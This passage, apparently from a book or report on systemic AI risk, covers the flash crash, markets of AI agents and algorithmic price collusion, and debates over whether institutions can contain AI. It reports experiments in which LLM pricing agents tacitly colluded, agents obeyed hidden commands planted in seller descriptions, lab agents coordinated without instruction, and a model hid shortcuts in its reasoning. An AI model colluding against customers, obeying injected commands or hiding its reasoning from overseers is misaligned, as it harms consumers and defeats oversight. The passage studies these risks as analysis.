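The traders' behaviour fits a network explanation of the crash better than one based on faulty machines. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. Their programs had not broken down, and neither had Waddell & Reed's. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the market was so close to a tipping point that any of millions of actions might have set off the fall. If so, finding the trigger matters less than finding out why the market was so fragile. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the same point about avalanches.

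### Five seconds without trading

CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, credited the exchange's five-second pause with the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, but it also had some evidence. In its comparison of the two markets, futures and shares fell almost together until the pause. Futures then stopped falling, while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling.

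Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of some trades in a popular S&P 500 fund reached the market later and later as the crash developed. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, and these reports began to be labelled as late. Prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust their information again, or the pause may have been necessary but not enough by itself. The pause and the labelling happened so close together that the pause deserves some credit for the recovery, but perhaps not all of it.

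Regulators soon extended the idea. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that they began trials of halts for individual shares in June 2010 and of new rules for cancelling bad trades in September. They later replaced the halts with price bands, which stop trading in a share that moves too far too quickly. They also lowered the threshold for a 15-minute halt of the whole stock market to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

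The results have been mixed. On 24 August 2015 the new rules halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold many shares. Traders struggled to work out what a fund was worth when some of the shares it held had stopped trading. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the whole market halted on four days. On three of them, it closed lower than when the halt began. Prices might have fallen further without the halts, but a pause can't do much to stop a fall caused by real bad news. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* had predicted that the reforms would reduce such disruptions but not rule out another crash from a different cause.

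### Why the market could recover

Investors lost money on paper on 6 May, but the companies still had their factories, staff and customers, so prices could return to normal within minutes. Exchanges could also cancel some of the worst trades afterwards, because a trade is largely an entry in a record. Nobody could reverse the destruction of cities in a flash war. The damage from the perfect storm would be partly reversible, because engineers can restart a power station but can't bring back people who died while a hospital had no electricity.

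The market also had authorities that everyone had to obey. The CFTC and the SEC had to coordinate, and the five-second pause covered only futures, but both agencies were part of one government, which could demand trading records, prosecute Sarao and impose new rules on every exchange. Two hostile countries have no such authority above them. In the perfect storm, governments might still agree to help one another, but the earlier harms have destroyed much of the trust they would need.

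Finally, the exchange had a switch that paused trading automatically, before anyone had to understand the problem. The pause did almost no harm, because hardly anyone needs to buy futures within the next five seconds. A country that paused its response to an apparent missile attack might lose the ability to respond, unless it had submarines that would survive the attack. If AI made those submarines easier to find, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared, the country would have less time to check for a false alarm. The perfect storm has no equivalent switch, because the disaster begins when the power goes off and people need it back at once.

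People could create some of these conditions in advance. Rival governments could agree to contact each other before acting on a warning, grid operators could keep spare power stations, and hospitals could practise working without AI. All of this costs money every year, and a company that cut its reserves would look more efficient than its rivals until something went wrong, so regulators would probably have to require companies to keep reserves.

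## Markets of AI agents: collective capability and collusion

Unlike the trading programs in the flash crash, which could do little besides buy and sell, AI agents built on language models can hire one another, divide up a job and pay for the parts. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general AI might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. They call this patchwork AGI, and they worry that safety researchers could miss it because they mostly test and align one system at a time.

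### A general system that nobody built

Suppose a client wants a financial report. Agent A takes the order and asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures, agent D runs code to look for trends, and agent A writes up the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to push the economy toward a market of specialist AI agents. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough. Shared protocols that let agents find and call one another make each new specialist easier to add. The market as a whole could then gain general ability slowly, or suddenly when someone releases a better orchestrator, a program that splits up tasks and assigns them. People could be part of this system too, if agents set the goals and hired humans only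 for narrow jobs.

The idea owes a lot to Drexler's account of AI services. However, Drexler imagined developers deliberately assembling services they can inspect, while a patchwork could form across companies without anyone deciding to build it. No lab would run its usual safety tests, because there would be no new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters that keep exchanging large amounts of information.

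The hypothesis is weaker if single models keep improving, because one model that can search, read filings and run code makes agents B, C and D unnecessary. The cost argument holds up better, since a firm may still prefer a cheap specialist to an expensive generalist. Companies have built few such networks so far. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) drew on conversations with insurers, banks, marketplaces and start-ups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They found that firms rarely connect their agents to one another by design, except in coding tools that hand parts of a job to temporary helper agents.

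### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade inside a controlled market, with rules set before a patchwork forms. They propose four layers of protection: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside law. They expect every layer to fail sometimes but hope they won't all fail together.

The market would have limited contact with the outside world. Agents would fetch information through approved channels, and a person would check important payments or programs before they took effect. But the market is valuable only because it affects the outside world, and every channel that lets it do so could also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim to have solved this conflict. Agents could also generate far more requests than people can read.

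Each agent would need a permanent digital identity tied to a legally identifiable owner, and so would any agent it created. Without this, an owner could have fifty agents praise another, and an agent that cheated could come back under a new name. The problem is already visible on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could trace its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 each on average.

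Identity makes reputation useful, and agents with bad records could lose access to the market. Before a high-stakes job, an agent would also deposit a bond, which it would forfeit if an independent AI judge found that it had acted maliciously or carelessly. The bond has to be larger when cheating is less likely to be caught. If cheating brings in 100 and the judge catches it one time in five, a bond of 200 costs the cheating agent only 40 on average. The bond would have to exceed 500 to make cheating unprofitable on average.

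The judge might also share the cheat's blind spots. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. The overlap was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which a market would probably choose as judges. Drexler's competing checkers have the same problem, and buying them from different companies doesn't solve it.

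Small charges on transactions would discourage agents from flooding the market with messages. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sent a million offers would pay $1,000, while one that sent ten would pay a cent. Tomašev and colleagues would also charge agents for cluttering shared databases. An agent whose contribution was 95% repetition would pay a high fee, because repetitive entries make everyone else's searches slower and less accurate.

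Finally, the market would have circuit breakers, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. If transactions suddenly surged, or one group captured most of the computing power, the circuit breakers might first raise charges for the agents involved and then, if that failed, pause all non-essential activity. The operators would keep the exact triggers secret, because agents could learn to stay just under a fixed limit.

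These rules would cost money, and careful agents might lose customers to faster, careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay more for agents with safety certificates, but they admit that the risk of a complex task is hard to estimate in advance. Somebody would also have to run the identity register and the circuit breakers, and a company, a government or the patchwork itself could take control of them and use them against everyone else. Much of the scheme doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows how well it would work.

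### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents want the same result but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ and they miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them. In collusion, they cooperate at the expense of somebody else.

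Miscoordination can arise from ordinary ambiguity. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents filled in the form correctly, and neither has reason to think something is wrong.

How easily someone can fix a failure depends on who governs the agents. A company that owns them all can rewrite the form. If the agents belong to several companies in one marketplace, the companies have to agree on what the fields mean, or the marketplace has to impose a meaning. On the open internet, an agent may not know whom it is dealing with, and there may be nobody with the authority to set a rule. Reid and colleagues organise their report around these three situations, each of which has more problems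 that no single organisation can solve than the one before.

AI agents can collude without anyone planning it, and on matters other than price. Gradient Institute also reports that agents being trained and tested inside leading AI labs found each other and began working together without instruction, though their developers meant each to work alone. If agents can do this inside a lab, a market operator can't assume that agents with different owners will stay independent.

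### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language models can share a resource without destroying it. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, the lake falls to 25 tonnes and recovers only to 50, so the same catch the next month would empty it.

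Most of the models Piatti and colleagues tested destroyed the resource. Even the best model sustained it for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

These were models from 2024, and newer ones may overfish less. But the incentive to overfish remains, because an owner who tells an agent to hold back may just leave more fish for the others. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint won't protect a shared resource and that whoever runs it has to set quotas or prices. Human fishing communities have often protected their fisheries through monitoring and penalties that rise for repeat offenders.

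### Buying dinner

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University simulated a market of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own AI agent. If a customer wanted a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, for example, the customer's agent had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay.

The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus its price, and set that value at twice the average price of the items. A meal that usually costs $11 is therefore worth $22. If a customer wants live music and the agent buys the meal for $10 at a restaurant that has it, the customer gains $12. If the restaurant has no music, the meal counts as worthless and the customer loses $10.

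When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that searched for themselves did worse, and worse still when they received more results. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

This is partly because the agents hardly compared offers. They accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time and almost never waited for the third. The researchers estimated that replying first gave a business an advantage of 10 to 30 times. A restaurant could therefore gain more from answering a fraction of a second sooner than from cooking better food or charging less.

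The researchers also instructed some businesses to cheat by claiming false awards, inventing reviews or hiding commands in their descriptions that told customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, while GPT-4o and some smaller models often sent every payment to the businesses that used hidden commands. The gap suggests that developers can train such weaknesses away, and the exact figures will soon be out of date. But thousands of customers may use the same popular model, so any weakness it still has will be worth exploiting because the same trick would work on all of them at once.

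### Two sellers who never speak

Sellers' agents can also harm customers by doing their job well. Two firms with similar products can each usually gain by charging slightly less than the other, which keeps prices down, but both would earn more if neither cut its price. If they compete repeatedly, each can answer the other's price cuts with its own. Fear of a price war can then keep prices up without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

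Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can discover collusion. Their programs tried different prices and kept track of which were profitable in each situation. In simulated competition, they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the other responded with price cuts that shrank over several rounds. Sceptics pointed out that such programs need long and costly training, and that a clever competitor could exploit them.

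In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave the same job to language models, which come already trained. Two GPT-4 agents each set a price in 300 successive rounds. Both could see all the prices from the last 100 rounds, along with their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves, but they could not message each other. They were told to maximise long-run profit, and nothing in their instructions suggested that they should avoid competing.

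Each unit cost 1 to produce. Under the experiment's demand formula, firms competing normally would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, 21 times each. One reminded the agents that a lower price usually means more sales, but they still charged 1.69 on average. Each earned about 28.6 a round, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.7 under monopoly, which is a little over half of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned them. The other set repeated the importance of profit instead, and led to higher prices, with profits close to the monopoly level.

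The agents' notes often mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced the agents' plans with a sentence about avoiding one. The next price rose by about 0.04 on average. A sentence about undercutting the rival lowered it by about the same amount. The written plans therefore affected prices, but the effect was small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. Retaliation was also mild. In the runs with the highest prices, a 10-cent cut by one agent was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round. Something else must have helped keep prices up, perhaps a reluctance to change a price that was already profitable.

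Fish and colleagues still found prices above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one firm had a better product, and when they repeated the experiment in February 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a related experiment in which agents chose how much of several goods to produce and ended up dividing the markets between them.

### The set-up matters as much as the model

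These experiments don't contradict Drexler's claim that collusion is fragile among many dissimilar actors, because they had two similar agents meet hundreds of times and see every price. One variation supports his claim. Fish and colleagues matched an agent that had the reminder about lower prices with one that didn't. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the reminder undercut the other and earned more. A firm that expects its rival's agent to keep prices high therefore has a reason to choose a more aggressive agent for itself.

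Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested language models in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs end up charging barely more than cost there, though this can take up to ten million rounds. Language models kept prices high even in this market when they were set up as in Fish's experiment, choosing a new price each round and seeing all of the rival's past prices.

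Bichler and colleagues found the opposite effect with a different arrangement. Their agents decided only once every 25 or 50 rounds, using a summary of past results. Each agent chose a range of prices and a probability for each price, and the software then drew prices from that range. When two such agents competed, each responded to a failed attempt to charge more by shifting towards lower prices, and both drifted towards the competitive level.

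In mixed markets, the two agents could keep their prices well above cost without ever settling on a fixed price. One agent would sometimes set a very high price, the other would learn to charge slightly less and take the customers, and the first would then drop its price for a while to win some back. An inspector looking for two sellers charging the same amount would miss this.

Bichler and colleagues conclude that an inspector can't judge a pricing agent from its model and instructions alone, but also needs to know how often it sets prices and what it can see. This is partly encouraging because a regulator may find it easier to change these settings than what a model has learned. But sellers choose the settings, and they profit from the ones that keep prices high.

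### German petrol stations

Simulated markets leave out many things, such as new competitors, angry customers and managers who override the software. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in the German petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change its prices more often and respond faster to its rivals.

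Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. Reid and colleagues estimated that rise at roughly 36%. A margin is the gap between the pump price and the station's costs, so a station that had made 8 cents a litre would now make about 11, and the price of a litre would rise by far less than 36%.

The pattern suggests that the software did more than help each station understand its customers or control its costs, because a station should have gained from that whether or not its neighbour had the software too. However, the study can't show what the programs were doing, and they were not language models. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition in practice, but weaker evidence about what newer agents will do.

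### A law that looks for an agreement

The main American law against price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a violation requires an agreement. Courts have long held that firms may watch their rivals' prices and respond to them independently, even if every firm ends up charging the same. This makes sense because a judge can order two petrol stations to stop meeting in secret, but could hardly order one to ignore the price on the sign across the road.

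When people fix prices, they usually leave evidence such as emails, meetings or a witness who wants leniency. Fish's experiment produced no such evidence. Neither firm made or accepted a proposal, and an owner who had given the same instructions might not have known how the agent was keeping prices high. Asking wouldn't have helped either, since ChatGPT replied to Fish and colleagues that it would not lead a seller to collude and that collusion was illegal.

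Prosecutors can still insist that companies understand their tools. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance". The warning puts pressure on careless companies, but it doesn't make independent pricing illegal. A company could study its agent carefully, learn that it avoids price wars and keep using it.

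### RealPage and the state laws

The best-known American case over pricing software was easier for the government because it involved shared information. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data about their leases and that it used the data to recommend rents to all of them. The government later added several large landlords to the case. It could point to people who had chosen to send their data to the same company, knowing that their competitors did too, so it didn't have to argue that the software had learned to collude by itself.

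RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025, without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The settlement barred its software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and required any private data used to train its models to be at least a year old. RealPage also had to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

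New York and California had already gone further. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents by pooling information from several owners, and RealPage challenged the law as a restriction on free speech. California's law covers every industry, not just housing. It forbids firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes suing easier, because plaintiffs no longer have to present facts at the outset that tend to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently.

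These measures work well against a common adviser that collects competitors' secrets, but they do much less about two agents like those in Fish's experiment, which saw only public prices. California might count one language model used by two sellers as a shared algorithm, but its ban probably wouldn't apply without an agreement or coercion.

Regulators could try to make tacit collusion harder by limiting how often prices change or how much of a rival's price history an agent receives. Settings like these mattered in Bichler's experiments. But an agent needs to see a rival's price to undercut it, so a badly designed limit could also protect high prices.

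Another option is to monitor results. Reid and colleagues suggest that online marketplaces check for matching price rises and suspend agents that appear to be colluding. They think the marketplace's rules would have to require these checks, because a seller whose agent colludes makes more money and has little reason to report it. But matching rises can have an innocent cause, such as a jump in crude oil prices that affects every petrol station on the same day. A regulator that knew when each seller adopted its software could compare margins before and after adoption, as Assad and colleagues did, but without having to guess the dates.

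Rules could also require sellers to keep their agents' written reasoning, which might show a plan to avoid competing. Reid and colleagues warn against training agents to stop producing such evidence, because the agents might learn to coordinate in ways nobody can read. Google accidentally penalized a model's reasoning, which hid shortcuts in much the same way.

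## Does spreading agency across a network make AI governable?

Exchanges can halt trading, and New York can ban landlords from pooling data through pricing software, so institutions clearly have some hold on automated networks. A more ambitious argument says that they will always have one, because AI cannot do without them:

1. AI acts only through networks of people, machines, organisations and rules.
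2. Those networks depend on people and institutions.
3. Anyone a network depends on can withhold cooperation from it.
4. Institutions can therefore contain AI.

The argument begins with the claim that agency belongs to a network rather than to a single machine, as Latour argued when he wrote that the US Air Force flies and B-52s do not. This is nearly always true of AI too, but only because "network" can mean almost anything. The automated companies in Critch's production web also form a network, and it no longer needs people. The argument therefore depends on two other claims, that AI's networks will keep needing people and that people can use that dependence to govern AI.

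### The case from slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

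Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI's capability from its power, its ability to change its surroundings, and accept that capability will probably keep increasing. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will gain power, so they try to give it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent it from gaining that power. Organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has done well with less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they put it in charge of anything bigger.

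Much of their evidence concerns how long adoption takes. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a child is at risk of abuse. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals tried it. It had done well in testing partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that would arrive too late to be useful. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings around it.

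Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that competition doesn't have to destroy safety. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners cut corners to keep up with rivals until regulation made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

This argument rests on experience, some of which is already out of date. The figures for working hours predate the sale of agents that could work alone for long stretches. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude leads has also grown quickly. But AI companies adopt AI unusually quickly, and a hospital still has to satisfy its regulator. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that people can rely on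 control without solving alignment.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, institutions have time to act. This is a weaker claim than that institutions will always have power over AI because AI depends on them. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the stronger claim when they predict that companies will keep AI under control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But a company has that motive only if it notices the mistakes and loses money because of them.

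They also concede that a familiar safeguard, having a person approve every action an AI system takes, is weak. They expect that the person will start approving actions without checking them or that the company will lose to a less careful rival. They put more trust in audits, in monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong, and in limiting each system's access to what its task requires.

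### Control over a machine and control over its effects

A company can fully control a machine that still does a great deal of harm. Engineers at social media companies can change or switch off the programs that choose what people see, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies have probably paid too little attention to safety. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on these programs, and regulators were slow to respond.

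They attribute the contrast with transport partly to how easy it is to assign blame. When a self-driving car hits someone, people know which product failed and its maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about what harm social media has done. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about chatbots, whose harms may build up through repeated use without any single event clearly breaking a requirement. A regulator who investigated one conversation at a time might find nothing to punish.

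Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than a machine takeover. They compare these harms to Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk, but her account relies heavily on attackers, such as the people who bring down the power grids in her scenario, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor worry about what ordinary businesses will do for profit. They also think these harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential. So even these optimists don't expect human control alone to keep AI's effects within acceptable limits.

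Their main remedy is resilience, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and support for the institutions that democracy relies on. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue for improving resilience without emergency powers, but acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence. They say existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform, and they have founded a research organisation to work on the problem. There would be much less need for reform if AI's dependence on institutions were enough to contain it.

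### What happened with print, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) take the network picture further in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that a large AI model, like print, markets and bureaucracies, is a way for people to use information that other people have produced, rather than an agent in the making. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters the model learned from.

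This describes a chatbot better than it describes the agents of 2026, which can plan and carry out long tasks. But the comparison is useful even if some AI systems are agents, because markets and bureaucracies have always depended on people, and people have often failed to contain them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was growing even though every buyer, lender and banker was human.

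Farrell and colleagues do give examples of checks that worked. Libel law and editors tempered the effects of print, and deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission tempered those of markets. But they stress that these checks took long, hard work by people inside and outside each industry, and that the results varied and needed continual revision. This history supports the view that institutions could contain AI, but gives no reason to think they will do so automatically.

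### When people become replaceable

A network can depend on people even if it could do without any one of them, and it can stop depending on them while many still work there. Suppose a port has 100 cranes, each with its own operator, and needs 70 of them working to keep up with its ships. If 31 operators refuse to work, the ships have to wait. The port then automates 60 of the cranes. It now needs only ten of the other 40 operators, so 31 of them would have to refuse to delay the ships. Once the port has automated 70 cranes, the remaining 30 operators could all refuse to work without delaying the ships.

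There are still people in almost a third of the port's cranes. Counting the people who take part in a process can therefore exaggerate their power over it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes in history relied on people and so eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs, a limit that automation could remove.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new work instead, specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. Many jobs also involve more than they appear to. A truck driver inspects the truck for safety, secures the load and does paperwork, and some of these tasks will be much harder to automate than driving on a motorway. They admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI handle a whole job, but think the loss of control would make this risky enough to deter them.

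In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi make a related argument about government officials. Some enthusiasts imagine a government in which a leader gives an order and millions of AI agents carry it out exactly. But officials also have to choose between goals that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, which created jobs during the Great Depression, had to balance stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. Staff at every level of an organisation make such compromises and keep adjusting to one another. A better optimiser can't determine how much of one goal they should give up for another.

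This is a good reason to think that replacing officials would go badly, but someone could still try. Shortly after Donald Trump won a second term, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and most of those jobs would have to be cut anyway. This was only one conversation, but an employer that believes AI is about to replace people may fire them while it still needs them, and they would still lose their leverage.

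### Why being needed may not help

People can use their position only if they are able to refuse to work. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people and used violence to make them work. A government with automated police might similarly be able to use force to stop the workers it still needs from leaving their posts.

Even people who are free to refuse have to do it together, and for that they need to agree on what is wrong. Farrell and Shalizi describe the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, which sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers could trust what they were getting. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers, mixed in just enough good grain to lift poorer grain into a higher grade, and kept the difference in price. The trade depended on the farmers, and many of them felt cheated, but they had trouble organising against a system that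 seemed technical and whose unfairness was hard to explain. An AI system that sets wages or ranks job applicants could be much harder to explain than a grain elevator.

Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may give governments unprecedented influence over what people believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Social media and chatbots could also help protesters find one another, so the overall effect might be to make organising either easier or harder.

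The number of AI suppliers also matters. If only one company could provide an important system, its refusal would stop a customer, but with ten suppliers the customer could go to another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and openly available models, partly because they don't want society to depend on a few companies whose flaws would affect everyone. They recognise that the same policy would make a superintelligent system harder to contain, if one turned out to be possible. Spreading AI more widely therefore protects people from the power of a few companies, but it also removes some of the opportunities to stop a customer by refusing to supply them.

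### Stopping a system and steering it

Even if people can refuse collectively, they might not be able to set and revise limits on AI, which containment requires. For example, a town council that can only switch off its automated benefits system can't decide who gets paid.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the people or systems working for them must have goals that fit well enough with theirs. A strike is a way of acting, but it doesn't supply the other requirements.

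Governments can lack accurate information even when they have great power to act. In Maoist China, provinces reported exaggerated harvests, so the central government took too much grain and more than 30 million people starved. More recently, Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and officials have learned to manipulate the statistics. Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to keep gaming their assessments if leaders use AI to conduct them, because officials can write documents designed to impress the AI. They don't claim to know whether leaders or officials would gain.

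Chin and colleagues also note that control is relative to a person or group. A ministry could fully control an AI system while the citizens it affects have no say. The claim that institutions can contain AI therefore leaves open which institutions would do so, and on whose behalf.

Those institutions also have their own reasons to want more AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences describes a close alliance in the United States between technology companies, investors, researchers and government agencies. The government considers the alliance critical to staying ahead in AI and keeping its military dominance, and the companies can use their position to influence lawmakers. A government in this situation is trying to restrain an industry that it also buys from and depends on to compete with China. It can still pass strict laws, as governments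 have done with banks and arms makers, but it is part of the network it is trying to regulate.

### How competition can decide what nobody chose

The fact that nobody is in charge of a network also doesn't mean that nobody can contain it. The best argument that it can't be contained comes from work on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Historians and sociologists mostly use the term as a criticism, because when they study a technology closely they find people making choices. Allan Dafoe, who later co-wrote the papers on structural risk, defended a version of the view in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) by showing how free choices could add up to a fixed result.

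He calls his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Groups of people try different technologies and ways of organising themselves, for any reason. Some of these choices make a group richer or stronger in war. Such groups grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, while groups that chose differently shrink or have to change. The successful choices therefore spread, even if hardly anyone wanted them to.

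Suppose an industry has 100 companies of equal size. Ten automate completely, the other 90 refuse, and none ever changes course. If the automated companies grow by 10% a year and the others by 2%, the automated ones will make up half the industry after about 29 years and over 90% after 60. It makes no difference which ten companies automate, or why. Interviews with all 100 owners would show that each had decided freely, but would reveal very little about where the industry was heading.

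Whether Dafoe's mechanism applies depends most on the scale at which one looks. Competition may fix the broad pattern over many countries and decades while leaving the details open. Jedlička's example of railways illustrates this, although he uses it to argue against determinism. British companies fought over the gauge, the distance between the rails, until Parliament settled the matter with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than 20 gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become standard. Politics and war therefore decided the gauge, but they had much less influence over whether a large industrial country would have railways at all, because a country without them would have been poorer and slower to move its army.

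The mechanism also requires strong competition. If a tax on automation reduced the automated companies' growth to 3% a year, they would need about 225 years to reach half the industry, and much else could change in that time. A government could stop the process by banning full automation, provided that foreign competitors didn't then destroy the industry or the country. Great powers, unlike companies, mostly don't compete under laws that somebody can change.

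Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. An accident at a power station mainly harms the country that built it, and public opposition in many countries severely held the industry back. No single authority organised this opposition, and many companies and governments backed the industry, yet people still contained a valuable technology, perhaps more than they should have. However, the countries that gave up nuclear power could buy other fuels and lost little military strength.

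Narayanan and Kapoor use this comparison to argue that countries have no obvious reason to race each other into careless uses of AI. They explicitly exclude military AI, where Dafoe's mechanism would be strongest. Civilian and military AI may be hard to separate, since the same general model can help run a hospital or plan an air strike, and economic growth pays for armies.

### Resistance and its results

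Jedlička accuses Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, of another kind of determinism. He says their scenarios extend present trends but assume that people's attitudes will barely change, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Yet people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise change politics years before AI can do what people fear.

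He calls this a social singularity, a break in the course of society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. The expectation could even prevent what people expect. If voters respond to warnings about gradual disempowerment by keeping human workers in important jobs, the disempowerment may never happen, and the warnings will look mistaken even though they helped prevent it.

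The charge is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss opposition, but they expect that pressure on each institution will weaken the others' ability to resist, and they give little space to strikes or mass movements. But their forecast is of what will happen if people don't act, and they wrote it to provoke a response and proposed several.

Jedlička imagines society dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on the industry, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or independence because of it. Friendships with AI could strengthen the loyalists, while other people might rebel against systems that seemed to watch them or tell them what to do. He thinks the conflict could end in new laws, revolution or the defeat of the resistance, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

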